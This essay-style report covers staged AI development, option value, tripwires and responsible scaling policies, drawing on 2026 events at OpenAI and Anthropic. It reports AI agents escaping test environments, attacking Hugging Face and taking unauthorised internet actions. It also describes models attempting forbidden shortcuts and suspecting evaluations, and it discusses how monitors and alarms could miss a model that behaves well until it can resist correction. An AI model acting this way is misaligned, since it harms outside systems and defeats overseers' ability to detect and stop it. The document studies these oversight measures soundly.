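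Suppose such a road would bring a benefit of 2 in its first year. After that, it would be equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 in total, depending on how much people come to value the forest. Building now has an expected value of 2 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 3. If the planners wait a year and learn how much the forest matters, they can build only in the good case. Waiting is therefore worth more, 0.5 × 10 = 5, even though it gives up the first year's benefit.

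Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. In this example the average later value is 1, so these planners would value waiting at 1 instead of 5. Arrow and Fisher called the difference of 4 quasi-option value.

Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when delay would cost more than the resulting information is worth. Delay costs the road planners 2 and lets them avoid an even chance of losing 8, which is worth 4, so by this rule they should wait. The possible gain of 10 doesn't affect the comparison, because they collect it whether they build now or later.

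Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) points out that in most business investments, firms cannot recover the money but can postpone spending it. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed the theory of such investments in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), which implies that a firm should often demand an expected profit well above zero before it commits itself.

The argument for waiting requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn. The OECD stresses the last of these in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. If the planners could learn the forest's value only by building, waiting would be worth 1 and building 3. Their best choice might then be to build a short stretch of road.

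Waiting can make sense when the open question is a mathematical conjecture and someone is working on it, because mathematicians can look for a proof while the system stays switched off. But a developer often learns how a system behaves with real users, including how often it fails, only by letting some people use it, which favours a small first step.

Waiting also has to be reversible. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause in AI development would end the current surge of investment and that restarting it would be hard. If so, pausing would give up an option too. But KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of development stopping for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget something so valuable.

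### A pilot in the standard example

Suppose the developer in the standard example can first run a pilot. If the system is unsafe, the pilot exposes this with probability c, causing a loss of 5, and the developer stops. If nothing goes wrong, the developer releases the system fully. The plan is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × [c × (−5) + (1 − c) × (−100)] = −1 + 9.5c.

The pilot is better than stopping only if c is above about 0.105. At c = 0.5, the pilot is worth 3.75, slightly less than the 4 that a harmless test with the same power would be worth, because the pilot sometimes does damage.

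A second stage can add more. Suppose it would expose half of the unsafe systems that passed the first, at a loss of 20. The whole plan is then worth

9 − 0.1 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 100) = 5.75.

When the unknown is a failure rate, the developer can calculate how large the pilot must be. If an unsafe system fails once in a thousand uses, about 112 representative uses are enough to bring c above 0.105. The calculation assumes that the system fails at the same rate in the pilot as it would after full release.

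### Dangers that appear only at full scale

If the property fails only above some scale, c is close to zero. The plan is then worth about −1, the same as immediate release, and a clean pilot gives the developer no reason for more confidence.

The Los Alamos physicists rehearsed the Trinity test in May 1945 by blowing up about 100 tons of TNT. The rehearsal helped them calibrate their instruments and practise the operation. But no number of such rehearsals could have tested whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because chemical explosions are far too cool to make nitrogen nuclei fuse.

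Physicists knew this because they had a theory of how fusion depends on temperature. Without such a theory, a developer may not know whether a danger would be visible early. Let q be the developer's credence that it would be, and suppose that c is 0.5 if so and zero otherwise. The pilot plan is worth −1 + 4.75q, so it beats stopping only if q is above about 0.21. The developer has replaced the hard question of whether the system is safe with the hard question of whether a pilot would reveal the danger in an unsafe system, which is often the theoretical question that remains open.

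Repeating a pilot at the same size doesn't show whether a system is safe at larger scale. Suppose half of unsafe systems fail only at larger scale, and a pilot exposes half of the others. The first pilot then exposes one in four unsafe systems. Two-thirds of the unsafe systems that pass it fail only at larger scale, so a second pilot would expose only one in six of those that remain.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks today's AI models reveal some of the dangers of stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that studying the models of 2023 to learn about these dangers would have been like studying human psychology through bacteria, because those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Current models can, so he expects researchers to learn much more from them. He cites, among other examples, a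 swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with similar aims could have been catastrophic.

That incident is good evidence that some kinds of misalignment appear before they can do the most harm. It is weaker evidence about a system that behaves well while it is too weak to resist correction, then stops behaving well once it could resist successfully. For that system, c could be close to zero at every stage until the last. To judge how likely such behaviour is, researchers would need a theory of how training produces it.

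### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists adopted a staged plan in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape, multiply and spread disease, and Berg postponed the experiment.

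In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The moratorium was voluntary, and researchers widely respected it.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. Physical barriers ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, so any that escaped would be less likely to start an epidemic. The participants continued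 to defer a few experiments, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and cultures of more than 10 litres that might make harmful products.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules on this model in 1976 for the research it funded. Scientists then used the protected laboratories to study the danger. NIH researchers put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. As similar evidence accumulated, NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979.

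Staging suited Asilomar because much of the uncertainty could be studied by experiment. If an altered bacterium could make mice ill, researchers had a good chance of finding out with a few mice in a sealed room. They had less evidence about what would happen if altered organisms spread through the environment, and the biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected in 1976 that nobody can call back a new form of life. The weakened bacteria partly addressed that problem by making an irreversible escape less likely while researchers were still learning about the risks.

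### Pressure to continue

A staged plan can become harder to stop with each step, even for a developer who reasons perfectly. Suppose the gain of 10 and the loss of 100 both already account for 5 in development costs. Once the developer has spent that money, going ahead gains 15 if the property holds and loses 95 if it fails, compared with stopping at that point. The break-even credence falls from 0.909 to 95/110, or about 0.864. A developer with a credence of 0.88 would therefore be right not to start, but after spending the money would be right to finish, even with no new evidence about safety.

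People also tend to give weight to money they have already spent, even when it shouldn't matter. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw had business students choose which division of a company to fund. When the chosen division did badly, students who had made the original choice gave it more money than those who had inherited the choice. A review panel of people who approved the previous stage may be in a similar position.

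Organisations also build momentum as they hire staff, sign customers and promise investors a date. The pilot is worth much less if they might ignore its result. Suppose c is 0.5, the developer heeds a warning with probability h, and ignoring it leads to the full loss of 100 on top of the pilot's 5. The plan is then worth −1.25 + 5h. A developer who heeds half of the warnings can expect 1.25, compared with 3.75 for one who heeds them all, and a developer who heeds fewer than a quarter would do better not to run the pilot.

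NASA held a formal review before every shuttle launch, but the reviews stopped protecting against one known fault. Engineers found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after several flights, and managers came to accept it because the shuttles kept returning safely. In January 1986 they launched *Challenger* in much colder weather than on any earlier flight. The cold stiffened the seals, one failed, and all seven astronauts died. The earlier flights were poor evidence about a launch in such cold, as some engineers had warned the night before.

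Warnings about AI are often harder to interpret than a burnt seal. Irving (2026) points out in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence. Irving is discussing pauses that depend on how rivals respond, but a review that relies on an ambiguous test result has the same weakness.

Developers also cannot undo some steps, however small they look. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. If an unsafe model helps to design its successor, deleting the first model doesn't remove its influence on the second. Developers can leave such steps until last, although that is difficult when taking one is the only way to learn what they need to know.

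### Anthropic's delays in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced two measures that slow the move from one model to the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wants companies to slow down enough to do the work carefully. He rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

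Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. The main purposes of the delay are to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, according to an essay passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who moved earlier.

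Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January, so it will judge for itself whether to take the next step. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was a real sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would then have later phases of training to do anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement to hide this, an employee would probably expose it.

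Anthropic's second measure is a trial waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that staff can still use the model for safety and security work, so they can learn from it while they wait. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models that then do the same. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that help from AI had made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

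Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The Straits Times attributes the gap between this proposal and Anthropic's own 14-day wait to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei says the company may lengthen its wait over time.

#### How much time the measures would gain

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, has estimated how much these measures would delay later milestones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates for Amodei's measures, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives one for a limit on the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable.

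| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Wait of 14 days | Anthropic keeps it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | It starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |
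| Capability research limited to 15% of computing power | It starts in January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI research |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges of outcomes. The pretraining delay gains so little time because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. A repeated wait probably does more because each late start also holds up the next generation. Lifland says it is generous to assume that the 60-to-90-day wait covers every incremental improvement. If a company applied the wait only to major new models, it could keep using small upgrades to speed up its research, and the overall delay would be shorter.

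Lifland and a colleague compare waiting periods with computing limits in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026). They find limits about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the immediate slowdown from a limit with the longer-term benefits of a waiting period. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any particular detail of their proposal.

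Delay can also add to the danger. In Gan's model, slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes society to the risks at each level for longer. Delay helps only if what people learn or repair outweighs the added exposure.

Amodei's case for delay rests on making a model safer as well as learning whether it is safe. In the standard example, the safety property holds or fails whatever the developer does. Amodei rejects this view of AI, arguing that developers' choices determine much of the risk and that the right ones can make it very small. If six weeks of work raised the credence that the property holds from 0.9 to 0.92, proceeding in the example would be worth 1.2 instead of −1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but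 objects that Amodei gives little argument that careful work can make the risk from stronger ones acceptable.

Two weeks may be enough to run many tests on a new model, but developing the missing theory of alignment could take far longer. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland estimates that even a 90-day wait before using each new model would delay the automation of most white-collar work by only about five months.

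## Tripwires: results fixed in advance that stop the work

A tripwire is an observable result that the developer decides in advance will oblige it to stop or change course. Without one, someone still has to judge whether the latest result is bad enough to stop, however long the developer waits between stages.

Physicists built a tripwire into the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team withdrew the control rods step by step while instruments counted neutrons. If the count passed a set level, a safety rod would slide in automatically and stop the chain reaction. The rod slid in late that morning, as Corbin Allardice and Edward Trapnell describe in *The First Pile* (1946). The reactor was working properly, but the team had set the level too low. Fermi sent everyone to lunch and then continued the experiment.

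### The parts of a tripwire

A tripwire has six parts, and a fault in any of them can make it useless. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a recent example, the company's monitoring of its stronger models during training and testing. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

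| Part | Chicago reactor, 1942 | OpenAI's monitoring rule, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Neutron count | Signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards |
| Threshold | A set level | A likely violation of a critical security boundary |
| Margin for error | A level well below the dangerous one | Staff treat an unresolved alert as real |
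| Who or what acts | An automatic mechanism | Safety, security and research teams |
| Action | Insert the safety rod | Pause the activity if nobody can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| Condition for restarting | The team could explain the alarm | Not stated |

The margin has to allow for delay as well as measurement error. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80 on some test. Scores can rise by 10 points between one round of testing and the next, and users may later find tools that add another 5. The developer should set the tripwire no higher than 65.

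People who design a tripwire are thinking about how to stop the work, so they can easily leave out the condition for restarting it. Without that condition, a halt may last only until someone senior loses patience.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the developer in the standard example goes ahead with an alarm in place. If the system is unsafe, the alarm stops it in time, before any loss, with probability 0.8. If the system is safe, the alarm stops it anyway with probability 0.1, and the developer gives up the gain. Proceeding is then worth

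0.9 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−100) = 8.1 − 2 = 6.1,

compared with −1 without the alarm. If the alarm stops only 15% of unsafe systems in time, the value is

8.1 − 0.1 × 0.85 × 100 = 8.1 − 8.5 = −0.4,

and the developer should not start. With this rate of false stops, the alarm must catch at least 19% of unsafe systems to make proceeding worthwhile.

A lower threshold stops more unsafe systems but also more safe ones. If it raised the probability of stopping an unsafe system to 0.9 and a safe one to 0.3, proceeding would be worth 5.3, so the developer should keep the original threshold. If the possible loss were 300 instead of 100, the lower threshold would be better, with a value of 3.3 compared with 2.1 for the original.

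The chance of a false alarm also grows when a company monitors many activities at once. To keep the chance of at least one false alarm at one in 10 across 1,000 independent training runs, the chance in each run must be about one in 10,000.

### Deciding before the result arrives

When this alarm goes off, it is probably false. The chance that the system is unsafe and sets it off is 0.08, and the chance that the system is safe and sets it off is 0.09, so 53% of alarms come from safe systems. A manager who says that an alarm is more likely false than true is therefore right. But continuing would be a terrible choice, because it would be worth

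0.53 × 10 − 0.47 × 100 ≈ −42.

People who have just seen a bad result can usually find a reason to discount it, such as an unrealistic test or a fault that an engineer has already fixed. The reason may be true, but a team that has promised investors a release date will look harder for one after a bad result than after a good one. A team that sets the threshold for stopping work before seeing any results doesn't yet know which threshold will be convenient. If it also publishes the threshold, outsiders can see whether it stops when a result crosses it.

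The term "tripwire" in AI policy comes from Holden Karnofsky's work. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes pledges that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will have certain protections in place, and will delay development or release if they are not ready. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) suggests capabilities that could trigger such a pledge, including the ability to help a non-expert make a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about whether a model will ever reach that point can still agree on what to do if one does. Several AI companies had put such commitments into their safety policies before the two papers appeared.

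A fixed rule should still allow people to recognise a false alarm. Fermi's team resumed work after lunch because it understood exactly why the rod had gone in. A good restart condition states what kind of explanation would be enough, and preferably names someone outside the project to judge it.

### The link between the signal and the danger

The developer needs evidence that the alarm catches 80% of unsafe systems. Engineers can sometimes measure this by planting faults. Suppose they build 50 systems with known faults and the alarm catches 40. They can be 95% confident that it catches between about 66% and 90% of such systems. Proceeding is worth 4.7 at the lower figure and 7.1 at the higher one, so the remaining doubt doesn't change the decision.

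The measurement is useful only if real faults resemble the planted ones and the signal is still connected to the danger. Even a plausible signal can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors, because survivors with many irregular beats were more likely to die. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped giving patients two of these drugs, because those taking them were dying at more than twice the rate of those taking a placebo. The drugs had suppressed the irregular beats as intended, so a tripwire based on heartbeats would have given no warning, but the trial's monitors were also counting deaths.

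Fermi had a theory that connected the neutron count to the danger. He could calculate where the count should level off after each movement of the control rod, and he knew that if it kept rising, the reaction was self-sustaining. Nobody has a comparable theory for language models. When the safety question is open because that theory is missing, the developer can't reliably estimate how many unsafe systems a tripwire would detect.

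That figure could be very low. If the alarm were unrelated to the danger, it would stop safe and unsafe systems alike with probability 0.1, and proceeding would be worth −0.9. If unsafe systems behaved so well under observation that they never set it off, proceeding would be worth −1.9, which is worse than having no alarm.

A mathematical conjecture has one perfect tripwire, a counterexample. Cryptographers can also agree to replace a cipher when factoring records come within a set distance of the key sizes in use, but a new kind of algorithm could appear without that warning.

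### Capability tripwires and failure tripwires

Karnofsky's tripwires detect capabilities, which indicate that a risk may exist. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, has one for hacking. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

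Whether a model can do this is largely an empirical question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests of Astra, then an unreleased model. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because those flaws might have appeared in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones, and during that test Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. A success like this shows that a model has the ability, even without a theory, but a failure is less informative because better tools or instructions might have brought the ability out.

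Other tripwires are meant to detect that a safety property, such as alignment, has failed. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks with a forbidden shortcut, attacking the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried the shortcut in 56% of the tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried it.

The 56% is strong evidence of a fault in GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's zero is weaker evidence that Astra is aligned, because a model that suspects a test might avoid a forbidden shortcut it would take in real work. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in nearly every case, one leading model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Here too, we lack a theory connecting tests to real use.

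Monitoring a model during real work avoids part of this problem because it covers the behaviour that matters. But it can trigger a response only after the model has started to do something wrong. That may be soon enough to prevent a data theft, but not if the first serious failure is irreversible.

### OpenAI's halts in July and August 2026

The attack on Hugging Face that Amodei cited began when thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026. Hundreds of them took part in the attack, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). An internal service the agents were using failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began to treat the failure as a security incident the next day, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Kahn dates OpenAI's discovery of the attack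 to 20 July.

OpenAI had no alarm on the model responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated below Critical for hacking. Even if OpenAI had tested the model against a threshold set at Critical, this probably would not have prevented the attack.

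OpenAI decided to stop the work after the fact. It halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet through their tools, then examined each run before allowing it to resume. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes another halt of this kind. OpenAI had suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed, and had then used those failures to design new tests.

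OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The pause began in late July, according to Kahn. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring.

In August, OpenAI applied a rule it had written beforehand. Its *Preparedness Framework* says that if a model in development reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and work could resume once it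 met them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI left itself a margin by acting before it was sure that Astra had reached Critical. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was the first model to do so, and by then it also believed that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

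The framework's wording leaves more room for judgement than a commitment to pause at the Critical threshold, which is how Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends what safeguards are sufficient, top leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The rule fixed when OpenAI had to act, but not how much it had to do before continuing. It also can't have triggered the two-week pause if the pause began in late July, before the finding about Astra.

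On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It wanted to do smaller runs first to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. The run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI had put new safety and security requirements in place. Since the company raised these requirements while the run was on hold, it relied largely on judgement both to stop and to restart.

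OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. The attack on Hugging Face had exposed a gap in its rules. But a company that rewrites a rule just after it has taken effect could also use the rewrite to weaken it, so outsiders need to see both versions.

### Anthropic's pause

On 19 August, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

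The pause followed two incidents that became public in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a UK AI Security Institute hacking test. Anthropic found that the model kept treating its surroundings as a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. The pause was a judgement made after the incidents, unlike the company's later delay to pretraining, which no incident prompted.

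Nolan describes new protections but mentions no condition for restarting. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the two companies' pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down".

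### OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September, soon after OpenAI introduced its new monitoring, an agent that should have been offline contacted a public chatbot while working on a search task. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

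The August rule gave staff 30 minutes to dismiss a serious alert or pause the activity, so the failure was in the response rather than the signal. Slow responses can cancel the whole benefit of a good alarm. If the alarm in the standard example still detected 80% of unsafe systems, but the developer stopped only a fifth of those in time, the value of proceeding would fall from 6.1 to −0.3.

OpenAI then went further than its monitoring rule required and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and after further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It would not resume training the model involved, and planned a new run with improved alignment.

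*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company gave a vaguer condition. OpenAI would resume training only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards. An outside inspector could hardly check that confidence, though they could check whether engineers had closed a particular gap. OpenAI added that it expected to pause again as AI develops.

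The pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking, according to 日本時事新聞. On 23 October the company announced that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

#### Automatic halts

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it still works if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops too.

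The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic rule triggers a stop. On 20 September nearly all the delay came after the alert, so a working Control Room could have shortened the escape considerably, though not the time the monitors took to notice.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains that frontier training now runs offline. Monitoring automatically stops the job and calls the security team if it detects that a model has reached the internet, so no human has to decide whether to stop. OpenAI accepts that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. This tripwire works without a theory of alignment because a connection from an offline system means that containment has failed, whatever the model was trying to do.

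### A release held back

On 28 September, during the training pause, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. The same day, the company published early guidelines for safety cases for frontier AI training.

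Jain's phrase suggests OpenAI had set a standard before the tests, but she gave no figure. Outsiders can't tell whether the model missed a fixed threshold or staff looked at the results and decided they were not good enough. OpenAI shelved this version and released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Less than a month before the delay, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. One version's good result was a poor guide to the next version's result, so a developer who relies on a failure tripwire has to rerun the tests after every significant change to the model.

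## Responsible scaling policies

A responsible scaling policy is a developer's published set of rules that tie further development or release to the capabilities it finds and the safeguards it has in place. It combines tripwires for several dangers with a list of what must be ready before work continues. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, including OpenAI, with its *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind, with its Frontier Safety Framework.

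### From hazard to report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, still described it as the latest version in November. Its treatment of chemical and biological weapons shows how such a policy works:

1. Name a hazard. Someone might use a model to make a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
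2. Set a capability threshold. The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon.
3. Evaluate. Anthropic's staff, and sometimes outside testers, measure what the model can do.
4. Require safeguards. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests, limits on who can use the model without them, rewards for outsiders who find ways past them, and protection against theft of the model's weights.
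5. Decide. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, judge whether to go ahead.
6. Report. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that sets out the risks and explains whether the benefits justify them.

Evaluations can be inconclusive even when the question is empirical. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic was able to apply the stricter safeguards without waiting for a clear answer because it knew how to build them at a reasonable cost.

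### Anthropic's policy since 2023

The table draws on the policy's own change log and on the list of updates that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Introduces AI Safety Levels and a promise to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separates capability thresholds from safeguards and allows six months between full evaluations instead of three |
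| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the threshold for automated AI research into two levels |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the range of insiders that security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy and ends the unilateral promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated research and Anthropic's freedom to pause by choice |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews |
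| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated research again and makes Anthropic disclose when it redacts a Risk Report |

AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what such models could do. It promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a more general public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels".

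Some of the early rules depended on predicting how a language model's capabilities would grow, and nobody had a theory that could do this. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still that far short of a dangerous capability. After a year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish this margin, because its methods couldn't support such confident predictions. Version 2.0 replaced the factor of six with informal estimates.

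Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, arguing that capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the dangers in question. That may be correct, but outsiders saw the company relax the standard just before it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use that month.

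Holden Karnofsky defended responsible scaling policies in *We're Not Ready*, an October 2023 essay. He thought the world was not ready for AI that could transform it and would have paused development everywhere if the choice had been his, but he considered scaling policies a good compromise with people who were less worried. He later joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy.

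### Promising a safeguard that nobody can describe

A promise to pause until safeguards are ready is clear when people know what the safeguards are. Anthropic could plan the work for ASL-3, estimate how long it would take and finish it, and if it had needed to pause, people would have known which safeguards were unfinished.

At the higher levels, some safeguards had been defined, but there was no known way to achieve them. For example, the research institute RAND describes a security standard called SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights. A developer who had promised SL5 would know what counted as success, but Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that meeting the standard is "currently not possible".

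Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to write an "affirmative case" once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. But no existing theory specifies what evidence would be enough to show that.

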